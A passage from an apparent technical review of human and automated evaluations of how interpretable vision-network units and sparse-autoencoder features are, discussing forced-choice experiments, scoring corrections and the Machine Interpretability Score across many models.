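The harder version may be unfair. If a unit behaved one way at its highest activations and another way just below them, the references would illustrate the wrong behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the activations of 15 random units and found that each had a single peak with a smooth tail and no separate cluster at the top. This is only slightly reassuring, because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the models in the harder test, and a smooth tail can still contain a mixture of behaviours. For example, a unit that responds to both corn and buses will have a smooth tail if the two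 sets of activations overlap.

Some of the harder trials may also have no answer that a person could work out. Suppose that one photograph in a thousand contains corn. A photograph at the 85th percentile of the corn unit then probably contains none, and neither does the weak query, so even someone who knows exactly what the unit detects can only guess. The drop can therefore occur even when people have read the strongest images correctly. It still shows that knowing those images isn't enough to predict what the unit does on most others, and the next layer of the network receives those moderate activations too. A score of 80% covers only the ends of the unit's range, and people who take it as a measure of how well they understand the whole unit will be overconfident.

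### Ruling out the wrong answer

Another problem is that participants can answer correctly using only the weak reference images. In the corn example, a participant who learns nothing from the cobs and kernels can still match the bus to the cars and choose the sweetcorn by elimination.

In interviews after the original experiment, a few participants told Borowski and colleagues that comparing the strong and weak examples had been crucial, because once they had recognised the weak query, the other choice was trivial. The researchers also looked through the trials themselves and were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

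Colin and colleagues measured how accurately people can answer this way. They took trials for two models from the nine-model study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the weak examples but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around number 25,000 out of 50,000, which give people almost no information about what activates the unit. If the task measured only how well people understand what activates the unit, accuracy should have dropped to 50%.

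Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%; 2,480 trials, 62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%; 1,840 trials, 46 participants). Both are above chance, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task are not comparable across models, because weak examples make it easier to eliminate the wrong image for some models than for others.

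### Correcting the scores

In the nine-model study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, ViT-B/32 ranks higher, at about 26 points above its baseline (they give 27) compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Subtraction isn't the usual way to correct for guessing, however, and it puts the model with the higher baseline at a disadvantage. A participant who understood every unit would score 100% on both models, which is 40 points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and 46.4 points above it for ViT-B/32. Subtraction would therefore make ResNet-50 look less interpretable.

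The standard correction avoids this. Suppose that people understand the unit in a share *k* of the trials and always get those right, and that in the remaining trials they do as well as the baseline *b*. Their overall score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, which gives

$$k = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

Colin and colleagues don't apply this formula, so the results that follow are this reference's own calculation:

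| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline in the control experiment | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Score minus baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Standard correction, with 50% as the baseline | 66% | 60% |
| Standard correction, with the measured baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

With the measured baselines, both models are at about 57%, and the remaining gap of 0.6 points is far too small to mean anything. Using the ends of each baseline's confidence interval instead gives about 55% to 59% for either model. The control experiment therefore removes ResNet-50's lead and leaves neither model clearly ahead.

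The formula assumes that elimination works equally well whether or not people understand what activates the unit, which may not be true. Elimination may work mainly on units that people would have got right anyway. If it works only on those, the 50% baseline is correct and ResNet-50 keeps its lead of 66% to 60%. If it works best on units that people otherwise don't understand, the correction is too small and ViT-B/32 could be ahead. The published averages can't show which is true, but comparing the two versions of the task unit by unit would help.

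### How much the control experiment proves

The experiment shows that people can beat chance without useful examples of what activates a unit, but not that they rely on elimination when good examples are available. In Borowski and colleagues' second laboratory experiment, people who saw a single strong photograph and no weak ones still reached 73%. They had no weak examples to eliminate with, so they must have learned something from the strong one. That result is for GoogLeNet, and we can't infer from it how much of the 83% for ResNet-50 came from the strong examples.

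It is also debatable whether elimination should count as a failure to understand. Many units take negative as well as positive values, so a person who sees that cars drive a unit strongly negative has learned something true about it. Allowing elimination is a serious flaw if the score is supposed to measure whether people know what the unit detects, as most readers would assume. It matters less if the score only has to measure whether people can predict the unit's output on extreme images.

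Both confidence intervals are a little too narrow because they treat every trial as independent, even though each participant did 40 trials and some people are better at such puzzles. With wider intervals, the 60.0% would almost certainly stay above chance, but the 53.6% for ViT-B/32 is close enough to 50% that it might not. The raw scores also came from the earlier study's participants and the baselines from new ones, so a difference between the two groups would distort any correction.

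The other seven models have no measured baseline. The two measured baselines differ by 6.4 points, about twice the raw gap of three points between the same two models. Shortcuts of that size could create or hide most of the differences among the nine models, so their ranking means little. The broader finding that scale brought no large gain is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the exact ranking. To hide a large gain, the bigger models would need much lower baselines than the smaller ones, and in the one pair checked, the correction produced a tie.

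Researchers could keep the forced-choice task and measure a baseline for every model, but they would need to collect many more responses. Colin and colleagues instead dropped the second query image, so people couldn't answer by elimination, and asked them to point to the feature or describe it.

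## Asking people to locate and describe features

People can fail at this kind of task because a model's features are hard to understand. They can also fail because the researchers tested single neurons, as in the nine-model study, and each neuron combined several features.

### Neurons or learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with directions learned from the activations. They took 80 neurons from each of two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that activate it most and applied non-negative matrix factorization to the whole layer's activations on those images. This approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of the same ten directions, with no negative weights. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responds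 to corn in most of its 300 images and to buses in the rest, this procedure should separate the two and keep the direction for corn.

Participants then did the forced-choice task with either the neurons or the matching directions. The researchers recruited 481 people, and 392 passed the checks.

| Task | Network | Accuracy with neurons | Accuracy with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
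| With matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| With matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The matched version is meant to prevent a shortcut. A unit that responds to fish scales will have fish as its strong examples and perhaps dogs as its weak ones, so people can sort fish from dogs without noticing the scales. Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weak examples from the same categories as the strong ones, or from broader categories when they found none. This widened the gap on ResNet50 from 4.7 to 8.9 points. After looking through the trials, they thought the control had only partly worked.

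The comparison shows that there is usually a clearer direction near a neuron. It doesn't show that a complete dictionary for a layer would be equally clear, because the researchers picked each direction for being dominant in its neuron's top images. Still, together with Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, it suggests that learned directions are easier to interpret than neurons, which are easier to interpret than random directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents similar evidence for AlexNet, where neurons were harder to understand than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

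The choice of unit also affects how the networks compare. ResNet50 beat VGG16 by 3.6 points with learned directions, but the two were about level with neurons. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition, since the learned directions in ResNet50 were spread over more neurons. The evidence for ResNet50's lead is modest. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.016, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

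### Six models and 559 photographs

In their 2026 comparison of vision transformers, Colin and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the final representation of each of the six models introduced earlier, using the patches of ImageNet's training photographs.

The researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 559 broader classes, drew one photograph from each, and used the same photographs for every model. For each photograph, they took the three features that mattered most for classifying it, which gave 1,677 trials per model. They didn't sample features at random because they might then have compared one model's important features with another's trivial ones. They also left out features active on more than 10% of patches, which removed between 7 and 90 candidates per model.

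Some features came up for several photographs. CLIP's trials covered 545 different features, compared with 1,305 for ViT-B, so CLIP's score depends more on a few features that it uses repeatedly.

With so many features, most got very few responses. In a pilot study on DINOv2, estimates based on 30 units with full data varied less (standard deviation 0.014) than estimates based on all 80 units with three responses per unit, all to a single image (0.028). The design gives a fairly stable average for a model, but it can't reliably show whether a particular feature is interpretable.

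About 440 people took part. The researchers kept the 377 who got at least four of six practice trials right, passed all four attention checks and finished in a normal amount of time. These people gave about 13,400 responses, including 4,470 descriptions, so roughly 8,900 were clicks.

### Scoring a click

In the clicking task, a participant sees a feature visualization, nine top-activating images and their heatmaps. The participant then clicks where the feature should be in a new photograph shown below these. For a corn feature, a good click would land on the cobs in a picture of a farm stall.

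The researchers score the click against a RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of the heatmap's pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let *p_μ* be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. Their formula simplifies to

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

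A click scores about 0 on the weakest pixel, 0.5 on a pixel of average strength, and 1 on the strongest pixel.

Suppose the cobs fill a small part of the photograph. A few very high values pull up the heatmap's mean, so perhaps 80% of the pixels lie below it and *p_μ* = 0.8. A click at the 95th percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.875, and a click at the 60th scores 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375. On a more even heatmap with *p_μ* = 0.5, the same clicks would score 0.95 and 0.60.

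Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level. It is the score for clicking on a pixel of average strength, which is different from the average score of someone who clicks at random. The following calculation is this reference's own. A uniformly random click is equally likely to land at any percentile. It falls below the mean with probability *p_μ*, where scores run evenly from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. Otherwise it falls above the mean, where scores average 0.75. The expected score is therefore

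$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$$

This equals 0.5 only when *p_μ* is 0.5. For the photograph with the small cobs it is 0.35, and for a heatmap with *p_μ* = 0.3 it is 0.60. The published model scores are medians, but medians shift in the same direction. With *p_μ* = 0.8, random clicks have a median score of 0.31.

So the formula favours models whose heatmaps are spread out over models whose heatmaps have small, intense spots. According to Colin and colleagues, foundation models tend to have more diffuse features. If so, the formula probably favours them over the supervised ViT-B, and correcting it would widen ViT-B's lead. The size of that change is unclear without typical values of *p_μ* for each model.

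Guessing could bias the scores in the opposite direction. People who have no idea what a feature is will probably click on the main object rather than a random spot. The features in this study matter for classifying the photograph, so many of them should be on the main object, and a participant who ignored the examples could still score well. If ViT-B's features are on the main object more often, that would inflate its score. Colin and colleagues don't report an untrained baseline or a control with uninformative examples, like the one they ran on the forced-choice task, so nobody knows what each model would score with participants who had learned nothing from the examples.

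### Scoring a description

In the other task, participants see the same display without the new photograph, write a short description of the feature, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers sampled about 300 features per model, spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest in the clicking task. They planned about 900 trials per model so that several people would describe the same feature.

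One of the two scores, plausibility, measures whether a description fits the feature's images. Each of the nine top-activating images is cropped to a 96 × 96 pixel square around the heatmap's peak. CLIP converts the crops and the description into vectors, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the description and the crops. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. Descriptions paired with images of other features averaged 0.19, which serves as the chance level.

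The squares are meant to reward precision. If a feature responds to a stingray's bulging eyes, a description that mentions the eyes should score higher than "stingray" alone.

Agreement measures how similarly people describe a feature. A language model converts each description into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between descriptions of the same feature. If three people write "corn", "sweetcorn" and "yellow kernels", agreement will be high. It will also be high if all three make the same mistake, which is one reason to measure plausibility too. However, measuring plausibility doesn't reveal every shared mistake. If a feature responds to a yellow grid pattern but all its top images show corn, the description "corn" will score well on both measures.

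### The supervised model came first

These are the medians for each model, apart from confidence, which is an average:

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
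| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues report these differences as significant (p < 0.001). The plausibility scores are close together, though, with ViT-S 0.084 above chance and SigLIP 0.063 above chance.

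The researchers suggest that the four models share foundation-style pretraining, which may produce features that work well but make little sense to people. This goes further than the data allow. The size-matched comparison has only one supervised model, and the smaller ViT-S scores almost the same as CLIP and DINOv3 in the clicking task. The features also come from a test of sorting ImageNet photographs into labelled classes, which is close to what supervised classifiers learn to do and so may bring out their clearest features. Testing a second supervised model of the same size and using photographs from another source would help to separate these explanations.

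Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which other researchers have treated as a reference for interpretable features, but it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the study, confidence was only weakly related to plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). DINOv2 is the only striking mismatch, since average confidence differed by only 0.3 points out of 5 between the highest and lowest models, and SigLIP had both low scores and the lowest confidence. The mismatch is still a good reason not to judge a model by how clear its features feel.

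### Changing the heatmaps, the dictionary and the judge

A RISE heatmap is an estimate, so a participant could click in the right place and still get a low score. Colin and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the same clicks against heatmaps from HSIC, another method that hides parts of the image and measures the effect. For each model, they also trained a second SAE from different random starting weights and recalculated the scores using only features that had a match in the second SAE.

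| Model | Median with RISE | Median with HSIC | Features with a match | Median with RISE, matched features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 | 80.4% | 0.864 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 | 64.6% | 0.802 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 | 50.1% | 0.764 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 | 50.7% | 0.791 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 | 76.6% | 0.743 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 83.7% | 0.698 |

Colin and colleagues say the broad order of the models holds when the heatmaps are made with HSIC. ViT-B stays first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops from second to fourth. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.714 (p = 0.11). SigLIP and DINOv2 still score low with HSIC, but the claim that supervised models are clearer than CLIP and DINOv3 looks much weaker.

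The two heatmap methods agree reasonably well. When the researchers treated the strongest point of each HSIC map as a participant's click, the median RISE scores ranged from 0.889 to 0.949. People scored 0.860 for ViT-B, which is not far below an algorithm with direct access to the model. Both heatmap methods work by hiding parts of the image, so they may share some errors.

The dictionaries are less stable than the scores. Between 50% and 84% of features had a match in the second dictionary, defined as a cosine similarity above 0.5. This threshold is lenient, since the directions for wheels and corn in the first section's toy layer have a similarity of 0.6 and would count as the same feature. Unrelated directions are rarely that close in 768 dimensions, but a matched feature may still have changed noticeably. About half of the features in CLIP and DINOv3 had no match, so a second team repeating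 the study might test quite different features.

Even so, leaving out the unmatched features changed no model's median by more than 0.033, and ViT-B and ViT-S still ranked highest. DINOv2 had the most reproducible features but the lowest localizability, so features can recur reliably without being easy to locate. Differences in how well the SAEs reconstruct activations don't explain the results either. SigLIP had the best reconstruction but came fifth in the clicking task, and ViT-S and ViT-B were 5.7 points apart despite nearly equal reconstruction.

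The use of CLIP in the description task also needs checking, because the same version of CLIP scored the descriptions and was one of the models being tested. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other image-text models. The new scores for individual descriptions correlated with the original ones at 0.70 to 0.91, according to their appendix table (the text next to it gives 0.74 to 0.94). Whichever model did the scoring, ViT-B beat all the foundation models and SigLIP came last, even when SigLIP itself was the scorer.

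CLIP's rank among the four foundation models depended on the judge. It came first with the original judge, but with BLIP as the judge it scored 0.316, well below DINOv2 at 0.372 and DINOv3 at 0.370. Using full images instead of squares made little difference to any model's score.

Colin and colleagues used an outside judge because most of the models can't compare a sentence with one of their own features. Using one judge also keeps its biases the same for all six models, but it can still suit some models' features better than others, as the BLIP result suggests.

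### Looking for causes with six models

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of a model that go along with interpretable features. These are their main correlations across the six models, with an asterisk where they report p < 0.05:

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects and regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
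| Accuracy at telling which patches belong to the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of features | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |
| Match with human judgments of broad similarity (THINGS) | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Match with human judgments of broad similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match with human judgments of fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Match with human judgments of fine similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
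| Overlap with the image regions people attend to | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The published figures are labeled as Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models. But six models without ties can't produce a Spearman correlation of 0.84, 0.91 or 0.99, because the possible values go up in steps of 2/35 and the highest are 0.829, 0.886, 0.943 and 1. The figures are probably Pearson correlations, which also depend on the size of the differences, so a single unusual model can have a large effect on them.

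With only six models, an exact rank test at the usual 5% level finds a significant correlation only if two measures rank the models in nearly identical or nearly reversed order. Of the 720 possible orderings, 3.3% give a rank correlation of at least 0.886 in either direction, and 5.8% give one of at least 0.829. The medians in the results table give a correlation of 0.886 between localizability and plausibility, which is significant, and 0.829 between localizability and agreement, which narrowly misses significance.

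#### Performance

From the first three rows, Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance are largely unrelated. A non-significant result with six models is weak support for that. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.48, calculated with a standard approximation, is about −0.93 to +0.54, so there could be a strong trade-off or a moderate benefit. All six correlations with classification and outlining are negative, which if anything suggests a trade-off.

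That tendency may only reflect the main result, because the supervised models had both clearer features and lower classification accuracy. Settling the question requires many more models, such as the 835 that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored automatically.

#### Locality

A feature is local if its activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. The researchers measure this with the Hoyer score of its heatmap, where *n* is the number of pixels and *x_i* are their values:

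$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \dfrac{\sum_i |x_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

For a heatmap of four pixels, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) give (2 − 4/2) / 1 = 0, and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 1) / 1 = 1. The values (3, 1, 0, 0) give about 0.74. A model's locality is the average score over its features.

Locality probably helps because a small bright spot on a corn cob shows people where to look, while a glow over the whole field leaves them to guess what matters. The bias in the click score can't explain the link with localizability, because it works against models with small, intense spots.

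However, participants saw RISE heatmaps in both tasks, and the researchers also calculated locality from them. If RISE produces blurrier heatmaps for some models, those heatmaps will score low on locality and confuse participants, even if the models' features are as local as those of other models. The shared display also weakens the researchers' argument that two such different tasks are unlikely to agree by coincidence. The researchers could check for this problem by calculating locality from the SAE's activations on each patch, which don't depend on a heatmap method.

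Colin and colleagues single out DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features. It scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 in the clicking task and is one of the most capable of the six models. But DINOv3 and DINOv2 differ in more than that training objective, and CLIP, which learned to match whole images with captions, reached practically the same localizability as DINOv3. Training two models that differ only in this objective would give much better evidence of its effect on localizability.

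#### Similarity judgments

The researchers tested how well the models matched people's judgments of which things are alike. A broad judgment might be whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, and a fine one how similar two species of butterfly are. Models that matched people's broad judgments tended to have more interpretable features, but matching their fine judgments made no clear difference.

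The link with broad judgments is significant on the THINGS dataset but weaker and not significant on Levels. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) cautiously describe broad similarity as "a stronger correlate" than fine similarity.

Colin and colleagues report 33 correlations between a property and an interpretability score, including those for two further properties in their appendix. If none of the links were real, one or two would probably fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Seven did, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them all, although the 33 tests overlap heavily. Only the link between locality and plausibility would survive a strict correction for 33 tests. The researchers also acknowledge that locality and broad similarity may be correlated across these six models, in which case the study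 can't tell which one matters. Both are worth testing in an experiment, since the study doesn't establish that either is a cause.

### Paying crowd workers to check labels

The description task only checks whether the words fit the images that activate a feature most strongly. The same is true of a test for automatic labels in which raters see the top-activating images and say whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, calls this perhaps the most common test of such labels. The label "corn" could pass even if half of all corn photographs leave the feature inactive.

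In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers check each unit's label against images from the whole range of its activations. A worker sees a label, such as "corn", and 15 images, and selects the images that contain corn. The score is the correlation between the workers' answers and the unit's activations. It is high only if images that contain corn activate the unit and other images don't.

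Having people check every image is expensive. At $0.004 per answer, having three workers check each of 50,000 images costs about $600 for a single pair of unit and label.

The workers also make many mistakes. In a trial with ten neurons, they disagreed with ImageNet's labels about 23% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the figure was 13% for five neurons with clear labels such as "lizard".

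Such errors are especially harmful when workers are looking for something rare. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 images contain corn. A worker with a 23% error rate would select about 38 of them, along with almost 11,500 images without corn, so only about one in 300 of the selected images would contain corn.

#### Choosing images and weighing answers

To reduce the cost, the researchers use SigLIP to estimate which images contain the thing named. They then show workers mostly the images that should affect the correlation most, such as those that activate the unit strongly and probably contain corn. Counting every image equally would then distort the result, so an image that was, for example, ten times as likely to be chosen as under random selection counts a tenth as much. They still choose one fifth of the images at random. Workers need to check only about a thirteenth as many images for the same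 accuracy.

For the errors, the researchers use Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. Suppose two of three workers say that an image contains corn and the third says it doesn't. With an error rate of 23%, the probability of these particular answers is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.136 if corn is present and 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.041 if it is absent. If 5% of images contain the thing named, the probability that this image contains corn is

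$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.136}{0.05 \times 0.136 + 0.95 \times 0.041} \approx 0.15$$

A majority vote would have recorded corn as present. If all three workers had said yes, the probability would be 66%. SigLIP can also supply a starting probability for each image. If it gave this image a 50% chance of containing corn, the two yes votes out of three would raise that to 77%. This method needs about a third as many answers per image.

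Together, the two methods cut the cost of the final study about 40-fold, from an estimated $90,000 to $2,160. The study tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B. This gave 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 180 images and three workers each.

#### Low scores, and SigLIP's part in them

The best labelling method had an average correlation of only about 0.2. A few ViT-B neurons had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. Methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because these methods describe only the images that activate a neuron most strongly and produce labels that are too specific.

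The best method was Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and colleagues think did well because it is designed to explain a neuron's whole range of activations. However, it uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and the researchers also used SigLIP to set the starting probabilities for the workers' answers. On ViT-B, Linear Explanations scored 0.245 and the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, scored 0.157. When the researchers used the same starting probability for every image, the scores fell to 0.102 and 0.093, and the difference was no longer significant. Linear Explanations still ranked first, but much of its lead on ViT-B came from SigLIP's starting probabilities.

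Another test by Oikarinen and colleagues provides some independent support for the ranking. They used the labels to find neurons that could recognise classes the ResNet-50 had not been trained on, and Linear Explanations again did best, though only slightly better than CLIP-Dissect.

The labels may be better than the low correlations suggest. Agreement among the workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 neurons and 0.19 for the ViT-B ones. Noise like this lowers a correlation even when the label is right. Better raters would reduce it a lot. In the trial with ten neurons, the workers' agreement was 0.40, while three of the researchers, rating images for the same neurons, reached 0.77. The workers also aren't experts, so the method may favour simple labels over ones that take specialist knowledge to recognise.

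The researchers found that, for a single neuron-label pair, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings alone. They recommend relying on SigLIP if a study can collect fewer than 100 ratings per pair, combining it with human ratings between 100 and 1,000, and using human ratings alone above that. Their own study collected 540 per pair.

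## Replacing raters with an image-similarity model

Participants can solve the forced-choice task by judging which photographs look alike, and software can do that too. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel based the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) on this idea. With a similarity model in place of the participants, researchers can score every unit in a network with little more computation than it takes to run the network over a dataset.

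### How the score works

The similarity model is DreamSim. Its developers fine-tuned several vision networks, some pretrained in the style of CLIP, to match people's judgments of how similar two images are. DreamSim turns each image into a vector, and the similarity of two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors.

For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues take the 200 ImageNet photographs with the highest activation and the 200 with the lowest. They divide these into 20 tasks, each with nine strong examples *E⁺*, nine weak examples *E⁻*, a strong query *q⁺* and a weak query *q⁻*. Let *s(q, E)* be the average similarity between a query and a set of nine examples. The calculation is then

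$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-), \qquad p = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{0.16}\right)$$

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value *p* stands for the probability of choosing correctly, and the MIS is the average of *p* over the 20 tasks.

Dividing by 0.16 departs from the published formula, which multiplies by a parameter α = 0.16. Multiplying can't produce the reported scores. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ(*q⁺*) − Δ(*q⁻*) is at most 4, and σ(0.16 × 4) is only 0.65, yet the researchers report units with an average MIS of 0.99. The appendices don't correct the formula, and an earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), contains the same one. With division, a score of 0.99 requires a difference of about 0.74, which is large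 but possible, so they probably divided.

For the corn unit, suppose DreamSim gives these average similarities:

| Query | Strong examples (cobs) | Weak examples (cars) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate of sweetcorn | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Bus | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.22 |

The difference of the differences is 0.47. Dividing it by 0.16 gives 2.94, and σ(2.94) is 0.95. Multiplying by 0.16 instead would have given σ(0.075), or 0.52, which is barely better than a guess. The sign also matters when reproducing the score, because the released DreamSim tool returns a distance, where lower means more similar.

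Using 5% of the units that people had judged, Zimmermann and colleagues chose α so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as human scores. They fitted nothing else to human data, so the agreement described next is unlikely to come from overfitting.

### Agreement with people

The researchers first compared the MIS with the human answers from the nine-model study. When averaged over each model's units, the two had a correlation of 0.98 and a rank correlation of 0.94.

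This result is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison has 14 points rather than nine because the earlier study tested two models in several settings. These probably include the settings with less extreme query images, where people did much worse. Any score that also drops in those settings will correlate highly with human accuracy, even if it doesn't distinguish between the models. The result also hardly changed when the researchers replaced DreamSim with LPIPS or DISTS, two older similarity measures that do much worse on individual units.

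The correlation over individual units is a harder test, and the MIS reached 0.80 with DreamSim, 0.70 with DISTS and 0.50 with LPIPS. The human scores are noisy, so no automatic score could match them perfectly. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 30 answers per unit and estimated a ceiling of 0.82. The real ceiling is probably somewhat lower, because the simulation treats the observed human scores as the true ones, and noise makes observed scores more spread out. Either way, showing that a better similarity model improves on the MIS would require more human answers.

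They also made predictions for units that nobody had tested. From each of two networks, GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The top groups averaged 0.99, and the bottom groups averaged 0.63 and 0.59. Then 236 crowd workers did the forced-choice task on these units and on randomly chosen ones. People scored highest on the units predicted to be easiest, lowest on those predicted to be hardest, and in between on the random units. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values. The correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.85, though choosing units from the two ends of the range makes a high correlation easier to get.

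The MIS predicts quite well how often people will choose the right image, and there is some evidence that it also reflects a property of the networks themselves. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) matched each unit in one network to the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In all twelve ordered pairs of four image networks, including DINOv2, units with a higher MIS tended to have a closer counterpart. The relationship was also positive in recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques (correlations of 0.16 and 0.14), but not significant. Zhou and Klindt take a high MIS as a sign that a unit has isolated one underlying variable. But a unit that merely detects blue would probably also get a high MIS and have a counterpart in every network, so the result doesn't show that high-scoring units represent anything sophisticated.

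### A survey of 835 models

On average, scoring a whole model takes less than an hour on one graphics card. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that using human raters would have cost over a billion dollars.

The models' averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, so most of the difference came from the worst ones. In the models with the widest spread, the scores formed two clusters, one of them just above 0.5, where units are close to uninterpretable. For example, a model whose clear units average 0.91 and whose unclear units average 0.55 would average 0.80 overall if 30% of its units were unclear. Its clear units would score as high on average as GoogLeNet's units, so the share of unclear units is more informative than the overall average.

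More accurate ImageNet classifiers had lower scores. The correlation is −0.54 (−0.59 by rank) in the plot but −0.5 (−0.55 by rank) in the text. Either way, accuracy accounts for between a quarter and a third of the variation in scores. Colin and colleagues' correlations with accuracy were similar in size but came from only six models.

With a sample of 835 models, the negative correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have other explanations. Many of the models are variants of the same few designs, so they are not 835 independent cases. Layer type also matters. Linear and convolutional layers mostly scored higher than normalization layers, which rescale activations, and LayerNorm scored lower than BatchNorm. Many newer and more accurate models use LayerNorm, so layer type rather than accuracy could explain part of the correlation. The survey is also weak evidence about foundation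 models as people usually use them, because nearly all the models had at least their final training on ImageNet.

Within a network, scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the layers, rise steadily, and drop again in the last tenth. Wider layers score higher, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The reported correlation with width is 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but the researchers calculated it from the averages of five groups. Averaging removes most of the variation between layers, so the correlation across individual layers is much lower. Depth could also explain the correlation, since layers often get wider towards the end of a network.

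#### Scores during training

The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and scored it after each one. The untrained network scored above chance ("substantially" so, in the workshop version). The average score jumped to about 0.93 after one epoch, then declined over the remaining 99 while the network's accuracy rose.

Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesize that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, which is weak evidence for a fish, and later replaces them with detectors that are more useful but harder to understand. Some of the units whose scores fell most fit this account. In the workshop paper, the researchers traced most of the first-epoch jump to one set of BatchNorm layers, but in the final paper they attribute it to the later layers in general.

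The untrained network's score makes the other scores harder to interpret. The network's units depend strongly on colour, apparently because random weights still mix the colour channels in fixed proportions. If a random unit happens to activate on reddish images, people and DreamSim can both match the red query to the red examples. They have correctly identified a property of the unit, even though the network has learned nothing. A trained model's 0.80 should therefore be compared with the score of the same architecture before training, but the survey only compares trained models with one another.

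#### Sparse autoencoders

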